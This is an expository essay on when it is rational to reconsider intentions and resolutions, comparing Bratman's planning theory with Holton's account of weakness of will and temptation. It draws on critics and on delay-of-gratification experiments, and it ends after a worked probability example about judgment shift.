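# When to Reconsider a Resolution: Bratman's and Holton's Criteria

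## What it means to reopen a resolution

In the philosophy of action, a resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to hold firm against desires she expects to have later. For example, she might decide in the morning to work through the evening, knowing that by then she will want to do almost anything else. When that desire arrives, or she learns something new, she can either carry on or reconsider. Michael Bratman and Richard Holton have both worked out criteria for when reconsidering is rational. Bratman treats intentions as parts of larger plans. Holton accepts most of that account and applies it to temptation and willpower. He agrees with Bratman about ordinary intentions but disagrees with him about resolutions.

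### Why people settle things in advance

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why people make some decisions in advance. Deliberation takes time and effort that people may not have when they need to act, so deciding early lets them act on thinking they did when they had more of both. People also need to coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own at other times, which they can do only if some of what they will do is already settled.

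Bratman's example is a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Once he intends to take it, his spouse can plan to meet him, and he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He has already arranged to see an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine, so he need only compare a cab with a bus. Bratman draws two general demands from cases like this. People's plans should be consistent with each other and with their beliefs, and people should fill in the means and preliminary steps by the time they need them. Within those limits, they choose according to their ordinary wants and beliefs, here by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

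An intention, then, is a settled commitment to doing something, which guides further planning and normally leads to action. Bratman takes it to be a state of mind in its own right rather than a compound of desire and belief. That seems right for the example, since a person can want both to fly on Sunday and to stay until Monday, but she cannot sensibly plan to do both. Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), follows him and adds a point that matters for temptation: an intention can move someone to act after the desire behind it has faded, and even when her present desires oppose it.

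None of this would work if people constantly reviewed their intentions. Suppose Bratman asked himself every hour whether the Sunday flight was the best one. Each review would bring back deliberation that he had avoided by deciding early. The reviews would also take more work as the weekend went on, because he would have fitted other plans around the flight, and to consider Monday properly he would have to rethink the hotel, the friend and the lift home. His spouse could not count on him either. Intentions therefore need stability, which is resistance to being reconsidered or changed. Bratman regards this resistance as part of what makes a state an intention. Someone who has settled on an action is normally disposed not to reopen the matter unless a relevant belief or desire changes, and to some extent she holds on even then.

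A person can therefore reasonably act on an earlier intention although she would reasonably have dropped it if she had reconsidered. The traveller may be right to take the cab he planned on, even if ten minutes with the bus timetable would have changed his mind. Bratman treats this as central to the idea that intending to do something commits a person to it.

### Resolutions, and two ways of thinking again

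Most intentions save effort and help with coordination. Resolutions also protect a person's present judgment from later desires. In Holton's example, someone judges that working this evening would be best, and working is also what he now most wants. He knows that by evening he will want something else more, so he decides in advance to work. Someone who drops a plan to eat at one restaurant because he now fancies another is at worst fickle, but someone who drops a resolution because of a new desire faces the more serious charge of weakness of will.

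Holton later gave resolutions a more definite structure in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). In his review of the book, Carl Ginet describes a resolution, on Holton's account, as an intention to do something paired with a second-order intention not to abandon the first when the expected temptation comes. So a woman who resolves on Monday to stop smoking intends not to smoke, and also intends not to give up that intention during Tuesday's craving.

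Reconsideration means reopening the question of whether to do what one intended, whatever the answer turns out to be. Revision means giving up or changing the intention. Cariani illustrates the difference in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, a paper on planning systems modelled on Bratman's theory. Someone plans a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical and has bought train tickets and booked a hotel. Then one of her favourite artists announces a show near Washington. If she weighs the concert against the musical, she has reconsidered, even if she still takes the train to New York. If she chooses the concert, she revises, which means cancelling the hotel, selling the theatre tickets and rearranging whatever else depended on the trip. Cariani treats when to reopen a plan and how to repair it afterwards as separate problems. Holton uses "revision" more simply, for just the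 change of intention, which is the part that matters for temptation.

People sometimes revise a plan without reconsidering it. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, concentrates on plans that people abandon in this way and proposes a separate norm for such cases. Holton notices something similar under temptation, where a desire may move a person so fast that she never judges whether giving in is best.

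On Holton's account, reopening a resolution takes more than having it in mind. To reconsider a resolution fully is to suspend it, withdrawing one's commitment until one has decided whether to keep it. Holton is not persuaded that the resolution stays in force while the person makes up her mind, because an intention is useful as a fixed point around which she and other people can plan, and she removes that fixed point as soon as she seriously asks whether to go ahead. A smoker who merely reminds herself that she has given up, and why, has not suspended her resolution. Holton admits that there are many states between these extremes and that people slide easily from reminding themselves into reconsidering. This is a difficulty for any criterion that depends on whether someone has reopened the question, since she may not be able to tell.

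The slide matters because a suspended resolution seldom lasts long when temptation is strong. She could in theory reconsider and then confirm what she had resolved, but Holton thinks that in practice the desire may overwhelm or corrupt her judgment, and that reopening the question comes close to giving up.

### How a question stays closed or comes open

A person can keep an intention in place or reconsider it in three ways. The most common involves no reflection. A traveller with a flight booked might hear that it may rain on Sunday and not think about the flight, then hear of a strike at the airport and immediately begin to rethink his plans. He does not decide whether to reopen the matter in either case. Bratman attributes such responses to psychological mechanisms that make some things salient and pick out problems. A person can also rely on a general policy, such as never reviewing a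 travel booking unless the airline changes it. Or she can deliberate about whether to deliberate, asking whether reconsidering the decision would be worth the time.

Bratman accepts that this last, second-order kind of deliberation is sometimes appropriate. But anyone who did it regularly would get "hopelessly tangled up", and it uses the limited time and attention that planning is supposed to save. He therefore focuses mostly on the other mechanisms, including policies, and calls them all habits of reconsideration. These are standing tendencies that determine, usually without deliberation, whether a given event makes a person think again.

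Holton sees a further problem with resolutions. He says that someone who is deciding whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. This seems too strong as a claim about all intentions, since a traveller can surely ask whether to consult the bus timetable without consulting it. It is more convincing about temptation, where the case for reopening the question consists largely of the attractions of giving in, and a person can hardly assess that case without dwelling on them.

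### Akrasia and weakness of will

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes weakness of will, as traditionally understood, as acting freely and intentionally against one's "better judgment", meaning only one's judgment about which option is best overall. This definition does not mention resolutions. The Greek name for such action is akrasia. Holton and May, in *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2012), observe that philosophers have tended to treat akrasia and weakness of will as the same thing since at least the mid-twentieth century.

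Holton uses a story about eating meat to separate akrasia from weakness of will. A man finds that all the arguments point towards giving up meat, but he goes on eating it, so he is akratic. In one version of the story, he has repeatedly vowed to stop and has given in each time. In the other, he cheerfully admits that his practice does not match his opinions, and says that he has never intended to stop and never will. Holton thinks that we would call the first man weak-willed but not the second, even though the second man's behaviour is odd and even culpable. Both men act against their best judgment, so the difference between them cannot be akrasia, and must instead be that only the first has abandoned his resolutions.

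A person can also be weak-willed without being akratic. Under temptation, her opinion of what is best may change along with her desires (a judgment shift), so that when she gives in, she thinks giving in is best. She is then not akratic, but she may still be weak-willed, because she has dropped her resolution under the influence of the desires she made it to defeat.

Holton defines weakness of will as the *unreasonable* revision of a resolution in the face of the contrary desires it was supposed to defeat, so not every broken resolution counts as weakness. Suppose someone resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and after one day is desperately thirsty. She would be stubborn to continue, so she is not weak-willed if she drinks. The kind of desire matters too, a point Holton credits to Alison McIntyre. A person who gives up a resolution because she has become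 convinced that it rested on a false premise is not weak-willed, even if she was unreasonable to be convinced, unless the conviction is a rationalisation produced by the temptation. Holton's first paper on the subject, from 1999, already included a condition equivalent to unreasonableness. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) quotes it as saying that a revision counts as weakness only where the person "should not have revised" the intention. Applying the definition to a hard case therefore requires an independent account of when a person should hold on to a resolution and when she may let it go.

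*Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) disputes Holton's ordering of the two failings. Drawing on Aristotle, it argues that akrasia is the central failure of intentional agency and that weakness of will in Holton's sense is secondary, an unsuccessful attempt to deal with akrasia. This description fits the vow-breaker, who presumably makes his vows because he keeps acting against his own judgment, but it fits less well someone who has not yet failed and resolves only because she foresees a temptation. Whichever failing is more basic, weakness of will is the one that matters for the rationality of reconsidering, because the man who never resolved to stop eating meat has no resolution to reopen.

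### One glass of wine

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, gives a case simple enough to test the criteria on. A diner values both pleasant dinners and productive work afterwards. A glass of wine makes dinner more pleasant, and a second would be very nice but would spoil the evening's work. Thinking about her dinners in general, she ranks one glass above two. She also knows that during dinner, when she could have a second glass, she will often rank two above one *just this once*. So she adopts a policy of drinking one glass. A policy here is a general intention, covering all such dinners, and hers is also a resolution because she adopts it to resist temptation.

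Then at dinner somebody offers her the second glass. For a short time she values drinking it more than refraining, and isn't merely attracted to it. She would still choose a pattern of one-glass evenings over one of two-glass evenings. Unlike the traveller who hears about a new concert, she has learned nothing that bears on her policy, since the wine is as good as she expected and the work is still waiting. If she drinks, she acts on her present ranking, so she is not akratic, though she may well be weak-willed. If she refrains after comparing the two options, she acts against that ranking, and it is puzzling how this could be rational.

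She need not be helpless, either. In a similar case of Holton's, a man has resolved not to drink wine with dinner, to keep a clear head. He knows he could resist, but he decides to have the wine anyway. Holton thinks such cases are very common, and a criterion of rationality is most useful in them because the person could go either way.

Bratman and Holton assess ordinary intentions in the same way. If someone carries on with her plan without thinking about it, they ask whether it is reasonable, in the long run, for her to have the habits of reconsideration behind her conduct. Holton, as Ginet explains, extends this to resolutions under temptation, even when the person has learned nothing new. He thinks it is a good habit not to reconsider without new information, so a diner who follows it and leaves the second glass alone is rational, whatever she would have concluded on reflection. Bratman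 finds it unclear how such an account could help a diner who has stopped to reconsider, since by then she ranks drinking the wine higher. He looks for a further reason to hold on, and finds it in how she would later feel about having kept the policy or dropped it (the no-regret condition). Holton does not claim that his rule helps her at that stage. Once she is reconsidering, he counts her earlier resolution as one consideration among many, and possibly not a decisive one. He thinks the diner should not have begun to reconsider, while Bratman thinks she can do so, find that she now ranks the second glass higher, and still rationally stop at one.

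## Deciding whether new information should reopen a plan

The diner who wants a second glass has learned nothing relevant to her policy, but people more often reconsider a plan because they have learned something. Bratman built most of his 1992 account around such cases. To separate them from changes of heart, he assumes that a person's basic desires stay the same between making a plan and acting on it. Only her beliefs about the circumstances change, because she learns something new or discovers that she was wrong.

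### How a change of belief bears on a plan

In Bratman's example, someone decides to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, then learns something new when she is nearly there. Whether she should reconsider depends first on how the new information affects her reasons for going.

After some news, she must reconsider, however much effort that takes. If the theatre has cancelled the performance, for instance, she now believes that she cannot see the play, and nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they cannot do. Bratman thinks this obligation follows from a basic structural constraint on rational intention.

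Other news would not normally incline her to reopen the question. If she hears that the play has had excellent reviews, or that the concert hall is freezing, she has more reason to go to the play, as she has already decided to do.

The hard cases involve what Bratman calls prima facie triggers of reconsideration, which give her some reason, at first sight, to think again but do not settle that she should. She may find that the theatre tickets cost more than she expected, which weakens the case for the play even though she has enough money with her. She may find that the concert tickets cost less than she thought, which strengthens the case for the concert. Or she may learn that a string quartet is playing nearby, which she had not considered. In each case she can still do what she planned, but the comparison behind her decision is out of date.

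The philosopher Donald Davidson described an intention as "like an interim report", a judgment about what is desirable given what one now knows. He saw no general reason to act on it if one's view of the situation turns out to be wrong. If he were right, the price of the tickets would remove any presumption in favour of the theatre. Bratman thinks the comparison is misleading because it makes it easy to overlook what people gain from leaving a decision alone.

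### Whether reopening would pay

Suppose the theatregoer has met a prima facie trigger. Bratman asks what would happen if she reconsidered. If she would still find the theatre best, hers is a wouldn't-change case. She might resent the extra few pounds but still prefer the play. She might also change the details, such as by taking a cheaper seat, just as someone who intends to hit a target adjusts her aim when she learns where it is. Her intention is stable simply because her reasons for going are still good enough.

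If she would rationally drop the theatre, hers is a would-change case, and the time and disrupted plans that reconsidering would involve now matter. Bratman therefore divides these cases again by whether she would gain more from changing her plan than she would lose by reconsidering. If she would, the case is would-change/worth-it. Otherwise, it is would-change/not-worth-it.

The quartet can illustrate both kinds of case, with some details that Bratman does not supply. In a not-worth-it case, she might enjoy the quartet slightly more than the play, but to find out she would have to look up the programme and ring the friend who is meeting her at the interval, and by then she would have missed the start of both. In a worth-it case, the players are her favourites, the hall is across the road and nobody is waiting for her.

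Her concern to satisfy her desires gives her a direct reason to think again only in a worth-it case. In the not-worth-it case, she should have chosen the quartet if she had arrived in town with no plan, but since she has one, she may reasonably go to the theatre. Having the plan does not count in favour of the play in the way that liking the actors does. Bratman says that intentions give people "framework reasons", which help to determine the options they consider. Those reasons get their force from how well planning as a whole serves people's rational desires.

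The theatregoer can make only limited use of this classification on the night, because working out whether she would change her mind takes much of the thinking she is wondering whether to do. An observer with the facts could classify her case, but she needs a method that takes less thought.

### Why the assessment falls on habits

Whether a person reconsiders a plan usually depends on habit. Bratman concentrates on the habits that govern responses to prima facie triggers, and he assesses them by their expected long-run effect on the satisfaction of a person's rational desires. A habit is reasonable if that effect exceeds "an appropriate threshold", so it need not be the best habit available. If someone keeps a plan out of a reasonable habit, without deliberating, it is reasonable of her not to reconsider. If it was also reasonable to form the intention, it is reasonable to have it now and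 to act on it. Bratman's account is two-tier because he assesses habits by their consequences, then uses those habits to assess whether it was reasonable to keep a plan in a particular case.

Ideally, a habit would lead her to reconsider whenever doing so is worthwhile and never otherwise. Bratman does not expect habits to be that precise, and Cariani explains why no test for reopening a plan could be. The test has to take less effort than deliberation, or there would be no point in having it. But if such an easy test always predicted what deliberation would conclude, nobody would need to deliberate.

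An invented example shows what an imperfect habit can achieve. Suppose a person meets 100 prima facie triggers in a year. Reopening a plan uses up 4 units of whatever she cares about, and she gains 10 units if review leads her to change the plan. In 20 cases the news is striking, and review would change her plan with probability 0.9. In the other 80 the news is minor, and the probability is 0.15. Reopening after striking news therefore gains her 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 units on average, while reopening after minor news loses her 2.5. The table gives the expected totals.

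| Habit | Plans reopened | Plans changed | Gains | Costs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reopen | 100 | 30 | 300 | 400 | −100 |
| Never reopen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reopen only after striking news | 20 | 18 | 180 | 80 | +100 |
| Reopen only when the plan would change (needs perfect foresight) | 30 | 30 | 300 | 120 | +180 |

Reopening plans only after striking news works better than either of the simpler habits, but it still leads to mistakes. She can expect to reopen two plans for nothing and to miss 12 occasions when she would have done better to reconsider. On Bratman's account, she is reasonable on those 12 occasions too, assuming that +100 is above the threshold. She could try to catch them by examining every trigger individually. Even if she made no errors, this would gain her at most 80 more units over 100 occasions, so it would be worthwhile only if each examination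 used less than 0.8 units, a fifth of what a review uses.

So far the example counts only what the person spends on reviewing and what she gains by it. Bratman argues that habits also affect how well she can coordinate, and that some of these effects don't depend on the time she spends on any particular review. If two people plan to have lunch, each wants to know how reliable the other is. Others are readier to make plans with someone known to be slow to reconsider, and to go out of their way to keep them, which puts social pressure on people to be steady. The person in the example drops 18 plans in 100. If her friends noticed and stopped including her in things worth more than 100 units to her, she would have done better never to reopen a plan.

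A person relies on her own steadiness in the same way. Someone starting a book has to make sacrifices long before she has anything to show for them. Bratman suggests that she can justify these sacrifices to herself more easily if she knows that she will not reconsider writing the book at every prima facie trigger.

Bratman (1987) first set out the two-tier account in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, where he developed his planning theory. Makowski quotes a passage from the book about a person who constantly watches for dangers. When she hears of a smog alert, she is more likely than most people to reconsider a trip to the library. Her sensitivity may protect her, but it may also make her so fearful that it harms her long-term interests. An assessment of her habit must therefore consider what it is like to live with, as well as the plans it saves or spoils.

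In *Le dilemme de Bratman*, a reconstruction of the theory in Bratman's 1987 book, Livingston (1993) reports two suggestions about reasonable habits of reconsideration. The first is that people should normally reopen a plan only when they meet a problem *for* the plan, not merely one that the plan poses. A lecturer who intends to give a talk next week still has to decide whether to sit or stand, which is a problem his plan poses. A fever and a sore throat are a problem for the plan because they call the whole talk into question. The second suggestion is that people should take a good opportunity to reconsider when a great deal is at stake. Livingston doubts that this holds generally and gives falling asleep as a counterexample. People lying in bed want to avoid insomnia and have plenty of time to review how they get to sleep, but anyone who starts to ask himself what he must do to fall asleep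 already has a problem.

The account also requires that the original intention was reasonable. Livingston retells Bratman's case of a politician in a television debate who plans to attack his rival on a certain point, then sees the rival argue that point unusually well. He has no time to rethink and would probably improvise badly, so he is right to go ahead without reconsidering. But if the plan was irrational when he made it, a lack of time to review it should not make it rational. That would be bootstrapping, creating a reason to do something merely by intending to do it. Bratman rules this out by requiring that it was rational both to form the intention and not to reconsider it.

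### Smart's Problem

J. J. C. Smart's objection to rule utilitarianism is a familiar objection to two-tier theories in moral philosophy. Rule utilitarians assess general rules by their consequences and particular acts by whether they fit the rules. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has the best results overall, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would do more good. The rule utilitarian says to keep the promise. Smart called this "superstitious rule-worship". He saw no reason to follow a rule that matters only because of its consequences when one can tell that breaking it would have better ones.

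Bratman calls this Smart's Problem and accepts that he faces a version of it. The objection applies to what he calls reflective agents, who want a justification for both the rules they accept and their actions. The theatregoer whose favourite quartet is playing across the road knows that her habit of ignoring such discoveries generally saves her trouble. She also clearly sees that she would gain by thinking again tonight. If she still walks into the theatre in order to keep to her habit, she seems to be worshipping it.

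One possible reply is that any reasonable habit includes an exception requiring people to reconsider whenever doing so is obviously worth it. Bratman assumed something close to this in 1987. By 1992 he thinks that such an exception is usually right but that a consequentialist cannot guarantee it, because a habit without it might sometimes have better results. He therefore limits his two-tier account to cases in which habit determines whether a person reconsiders. The account no longer covers cases in which it is obvious to a person that hers is a would-change/worth-it case. For Bratman, that fact by itself obliges her to reconsider, much as learning that the theatre had cancelled the play would, even if she does not yet know which alternative she will choose.

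In the invented example, the reply does not affect most of the 12 missed occasions, because the person does not notice what she is missing. If one of them became obvious to her, she could no longer appeal to the overall success of her habit. Bratman thinks this will not happen often enough to make plans unstable, since people writing a book or going to meet a friend seldom find it obvious that they should give up. This is plausible for unexpected news, but less so for temptation, which can make giving up look obviously right every evening.

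Bratman holds that an obvious worth-it case obliges a person to reconsider only "in the absence of a special reason to distrust my own judgment". Without this exception, the rule would be no use to anyone under temptation. The diner may find it obvious at nine o'clock that her policy is not worth keeping tonight, and the stronger the temptation, the more obvious this will seem. She would then have to reopen her resolution in exactly the circumstances for which she made it. Under the exception, its seeming obvious does not settle the matter, because she knows how she tends to judge these things after a drink. Keeping to her policy is not rule worship either, because she has evidence that breaking it may not bring the better result she expects.

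Bratman (1992) does not explain what counts as a special reason, and this matters a lot in cases of temptation. Distrust makes good sense when temptation changes a person's beliefs. If the diner becomes convinced that she works perfectly well after two glasses, her record of wasted evenings is evidence against that belief. Distrust makes less sense if she temporarily values the second glass more, since she may be right that she does.

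*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) sketches a more general argument for distrust, that a person's disagreement with her own resolute self may defeat her irresolute judgment. This would cover the diner whose values have shifted as well as the one whose beliefs have. But anyone who changes her mind disagrees with her earlier self. The theatregoer who has just found out about the quartet does, and nobody thinks she should therefore distrust her judgment. So disagreement alone cannot justify the distrust. There must also be some reason to think the earlier self was better placed to judge, and the theatregoer's earlier self was not, because she knew less then.

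### Six views of stability

Bratman defends the fourth of six views open to people who agree that intentions are real states of mind, distinct from desires and beliefs. Davidson's remark suggests the interim-report view. Edward McClennen, a theorist of rational choice, recommends a version of the fifth called resolute choice, under which a person carries out a plan that belongs to a justified policy even when another act now looks better. Bratman tentatively attributes the sixth to Michael Robins, who identified intentions with a kind of normative commitment.

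| View | What makes an intention stable | If changing the plan would obviously pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interim report | Only the continuing strength of the reasons for the act | Reconsider |
| 2. Interim report plus costs | Also the cost of reconsidering | Reconsider |
| 3. Restricted two-tier, costs only | Habits that come as close as possible to reopening all and only worth-it cases | Reconsider |
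| 4. Restricted two-tier with coordination | Habits assessed also by how they help people coordinate | Reconsider, unless there is special reason for distrust |
| 5. Unrestricted two-tier | The same habits as in view 4, with no exemption for obvious cases | Keep the plan if a justified habit says so |
| 6. Intrinsic stability | Something in the nature of intention itself | Bratman does not say |

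The second view explains why the theatregoer may ignore a quartet that she would only slightly prefer. It does not explain how she manages to ignore it without working out whether reconsidering is worthwhile, so Bratman brings in habits. He moves from the third view to the fourth because of the lunches and the book. He suspects that the sixth leads to bootstrapping, since it seems to make merely intending something a reason to do it.

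The restricted and unrestricted two-tier accounts agree about nearly all ordinary cases. They differ only when a person has a justified habit of sticking to her plans, but it is obvious to her that she would do better from now on by giving up the current one. On the restricted account, she should reconsider unless she has a special reason to distrust herself. On the unrestricted account, she should carry on, because consequences matter only for justifying the habit, and the habit is already justified.

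McClennen argues that Bratman's own premises lead to the unrestricted account. Bratman allows that habits can be justified by helping people to coordinate, including with their own future selves. Sometimes a person can get a benefit now only if she will later carry out a plan that no longer serves her, and a habit of making exceptions would then lose her the benefit. Bratman accepts the point about coordination but not the conclusion. A reflective person who followed the unrestricted account would have to believe both that her habit is justified by its consequences and that she should ignore an overwhelming argument from consequences in the case before her. Bratman conjectures that the designer of an artificial planner could accept the account, since the designer only has to choose the planner's habits.

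McClennen and Bratman disagree about what a justification of a habit must do. If it need only show that the habit is worth having, McClennen has a strong case, since some benefits may be available only to people who make no exceptions. Bratman thinks it must satisfy the person when she acts, when she can see what she would gain by breaking the habit. This standard is harder to meet, and some of his later critics doubt that the restricted account meets it either.

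### Later criticism of the account

Makowski objects that Bratman makes stability depend almost entirely on the planner's psychology and says little about how fast the world around her is changing. In one of his examples, a businessman is intent on merging his company with another. He has prepared his employees, invested in advertising and considered no alternatives. Then the other company withdraws to pursue a better opportunity, and his own suffers huge losses. In later work, Bratman argued in favour of stability that acting on a plan tends to make it more sensible to continue, which he called a snowball effect. Makowski replies that continuing can be catastrophic for someone who does not know how unstable his surroundings are. He recommends "plasticity", which includes deliberately leaving the means open and having alternatives ready.

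The two-tier account can accommodate much of this. If the minor news in the invented example changed the plan with probability 0.5 instead of 0.15, always reopening would bring 180 units and reopening only after striking news would still bring 100. So how steady a person should be depends on how often news turns out to matter, and Bratman can criticise Mark for habits that do not suit his business. Makowski adds advice about an earlier stage, when a person can still draw up a plan that will not fail at the first surprise.

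In *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions*, a comment published with Bratman's paper, Smith (1992) explains stability differently. He agrees that intentions rationally resist reconsideration, but thinks this can be a by-product of how any system schedules its mental tasks if its reasoning takes time or uses other resources. Presumably, while a person is busy with one question, her answers to the others stay as they are. This may well explain why many plans survive, but it does not by itself settle whether the theatregoer should have put the quartet at the top of her list. Smith also doubts that reflection can override every rule that governs practical reasoning. If he is right, people cannot always do what Bratman's reply to Smart requires, which is to set a habit aside whenever they see that it is failing them.

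Livingston objects to judging single cases by habits. He points out that a reasonable habit will sometimes lead a person to overlook a drastic change in her circumstances. On the theory, she still counts as rational, which in effect excuses her irrational action. He also imagines someone who wrongly concludes that an obstacle is insurmountable because muddled thinking keeps him from seeing a way round it. The man begins to reconsider a project in which he has made a large investment that he can't recover. On Bratman's account, the muddle is irrelevant as long as the man's general habit is a good one.

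Livingston would replace the test of habits with a test of the person's own reasons. On his view, reconsidering is rational if and only if those reasons support it at least as well as not reconsidering, and the same standard applies to not reconsidering. He admits that observers often cannot know what a person was thinking, but replies that they often cannot know the long-run results of the person's habits either.

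The two tests agree more often than this suggests. On the 12 missed occasions in the invented example, the person has seen only minor news, and she has good reason to leave her plan alone because reopening it would lose her 2.5 units on average. She would therefore pass Livingston's test too. The tests disagree when she has striking news in front of her but, through a lapse in her usually good habit, doesn't reconsider. Livingston would call her irrational, and that seems the better verdict on what she did. Bratman's account explains why she may still have no reason to change her habits.

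Hinchman (2014), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, raises another worry by asking why a person should, when she acts, be bound by an intention that she would drop if she deliberated again. It is easy to see why her earlier self would want to bind her, but he thinks it remains to be shown why her later self should accept this as rational. He also thinks that people need to make sense of what they are doing each time they commit themselves, and a habit's good results on other occasions do not obviously help them do that.

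Bratman's later work moves in this direction. Ferrero uses Bratman's 2010 and 2012 papers to list features that a genuine norm of stability over time should have. One is that conforming to the norm should matter in each instance, and not just because of some general benefit. The 1992 account lacks this feature, because it supports keeping a plan in a particular case only through a habit that is beneficial in general. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman asks whether norms of planning, including stability, would survive a planning agent's own reflection, the kind of scrutiny that gave rise to Smart's Problem.

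## Telling temptation from new information

The theatregoer who hears about the quartet and the diner who wants a second glass can both truthfully say that their plan no longer looks best. The theatregoer has learned something, while the diner is tempted, meaning that she is temporarily drawn to an option she ranks lower both before and after. A criterion for reopening plans does little to help people who cannot tell which position they are in.

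Holton thinks temptation is often hard to tell from new information because it tends to change people's judgments about which option is best, as well as what they want. The diner could ask herself at nine o'clock which option is best and compare her answer with the one she gave that morning, but either temptation or new information could have changed it.

### Judgment shift

Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, quotes Holton's claim that "as a matter of empirical fact, temptation normally induces judgment shift". So a smoker who gives in usually thinks, for the moment, that smoking is the better option. "Judgment shift" also covers someone who has not considered the matter but would now judge differently if she did.

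Holton does not think that all strong desires work like this and, as Ferrero explains in a review of his book, treats addiction differently. Holton draws on experiments by Cindy Wyvell and Kent Berridge, who found that addiction in animals separates wanting from liking, and he suggests that addiction in humans separates wanting from judging. An addict may therefore take the drug while still believing that she should not. So we can't tell whether a person is tempted just by checking whether her judgment has changed, since the addict's may stay the same and the theatregoer's changes without temptation.

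### What the experiments found

Holton's evidence comes mainly from experiments with children. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes Walter Mischel's work, in which children could ring a bell at any time to get one cookie, or wait until an adult came in and get two. Children who could see the reward for waiting did far worse than those who could not, although Mischel had expected the sight of it to help them wait longer. Children who could see the smaller reward did equally badly. The successful ones covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap.

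Holton suggests that the sight of the cookies made the children reconsider. That fits the results, but we cannot tell what a child was thinking from how long she waited. She might have rung the bell while still believing that two cookies later would be better, or she might have come to prefer one now. If she did not know when the adult would return, she might also have learned something by waiting. Each minute gave her some reason to expect a longer wait than she had first supposed, so giving up could be sensible.

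Holton adds that strong self-control in these children predicts later success very well. Watts and colleagues (2018) found a much weaker connection in a replication focused on children whose mothers had not completed college. Each extra minute of waiting at age four predicted a gain of about a tenth of a standard deviation in achievement at 15. This was half the size of the original correlation, and it fell by two thirds after they controlled for family background, early cognitive ability and home environment. Their result weakens the case that holding out brings lasting benefits, but it does not bear on whether seeing a reward makes waiting harder.

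To find out whether judgment shifts, researchers have to measure how much people value the options. Karniol and Miller (1983), in *Why Not Wait?*, did this in three studies with 158 third-grade children, who could have a less preferred reward immediately or a preferred one if they waited. In the first study, the preferred reward was in front of the children, and after ten minutes they valued it less than at the start. In the second, this happened only when the two rewards had initially been very close in value. In the third, Karniol and Miller varied how similar and how noticeable the rewards were, and timed how long the children waited. The children gave up soonest in the conditions where the preferred reward had lost the most value.

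Karniol and Miller conclude that people change how they value the outcomes before their self-control lapses. The order matters to Holton because a change that came only after the lapse could be an excuse for it. But the studies are a narrow basis for a claim about how temptation normally affects people. The children were about eight or nine, and valuing a treat less is not the same as judging it best to stop waiting. The third study also compared conditions rather than individual children, so it leaves open whether the children who gave up were the ones whose valuations had fallen.

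Holton accepts the restriction to rewards of similar value. He notes that when the reward for holding out is much larger, thinking about it seems to strengthen people's resolve. The restriction may exclude fewer cases than it appears to. A smoker's health matters far more to her than a cigarette, but she faces one cigarette at a time and thinks that no single one will do her much harm, so the two options may look close in value on each occasion.

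Nisan and Koriat (1977) contrasted two explanations of why young children take small early rewards. One is that delay makes the larger reward seem less valuable or less certain, so the child prefers the smaller one. The other, from psychoanalysis, is that the choice results from a conflict within the child. In *The Effect of Cognitive Restructuring on Delay of Gratification*, Nisan and Koriat (1984) asked kindergarten children to choose between a small reward now and a large one later. They then told each child about another child who had chosen the opposite and asked for reasons that would justify that choice. Producing reasons to wait changed the children's later choices, but producing reasons to take the small reward did not. So thinking of arguments for giving in does not always corrupt judgment, at least in children who are choosing between rewards rather than sitting through a wait.

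Physical state may explain part of the difference. The Association for Psychological Science's *Want To Resist Temptation?* describes research by Loran Nordgren and Eileen Chou on how temptation affects attention and valuation. One of their experiments used an erotic film to vary arousal among 49 male students in committed relationships. Nordgren says that hunger, thirst, craving and similar states determine whether the same mental processes lead to impulsive behaviour or to self-control. A dieter who sees a cake may think first of the diet. This supports Holton's view that temptation affects valuation, but the effect can go either way, so "normally" seems too strong unless it refers to people already in a state of craving, who are the ones who most need their resolutions.

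### Why judgment might shift

Holton's explanation begins with what a person expects herself to do. The diner feels an urge to have the second glass and realises that she will probably have it, though she still believes she would do better to refuse. Psychologists call the discomfort of such a clash cognitive dissonance. She can remove it by deciding that the second glass is worth having, since then she need not think her choice stupid. This isn't rational, but it lets her make sense of what she does, and Liberman calls it a sense-making process.

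Ferrero points out that this explanation is Holton's own. Karniol and Miller support the claim that judgments shift but do not explain how temptation shifts them. Ferrero asks why the diner should expect to give in at all, and why she should change her opinion of the wine rather than her prediction. He also suggests a simpler explanation, that temptation changes her judgment just by fixing her attention on what is good about the wine. Liberman's account helps with his first question. She argues that temptation makes it seem to a person that she has a reason to give in, which would explain why she feels pressure to do so.

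The evidence does not settle the matter. Karniol and Miller's second study fits Holton's explanation fairly well, because a child who thinks one reward far better has little reason to expect to give in, and so has no clash to remove. Mischel's results fit an explanation based on attention better, since the children changed what they attended to by covering their eyes, and this could only indirectly have changed what they expected of themselves. Mead and Patrick provide some evidence that people infer how much they value a temptation from how they respond to it. In one of their four experiments, people who put off a temptation to an unspecified other time wanted it less and consumed less of it over the following week, but only when the experimenters had induced them to postpone it, not when the experimenters had imposed the delay. Holton's explanation requires something similar to happen before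 the person acts, when she only expects to give in.

If dissonance is the cause, the diner protects her judgment by being confident that she can refuse. If attention is the cause, she would do better to have the bottle moved to the other end of the table.

### Signs of temptation

Someone who cannot rely on her present opinion of what is best can still ask how she formed it. One useful sign is whether she expected her opinion to change when she made the resolution. The diner adopted her policy because she knew that a second glass would look good to her at dinner, so when it does, she has learned almost nothing.

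Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose that in the morning she gives a 5% chance that a second glass really will be best that night. If it is best, there is a 95% chance that it will seem so at nine. But she knows herself, and thinks that there is an 80% chance that it will seem best even if it isn't. When it does seem best, the probability that it is best is

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.06.

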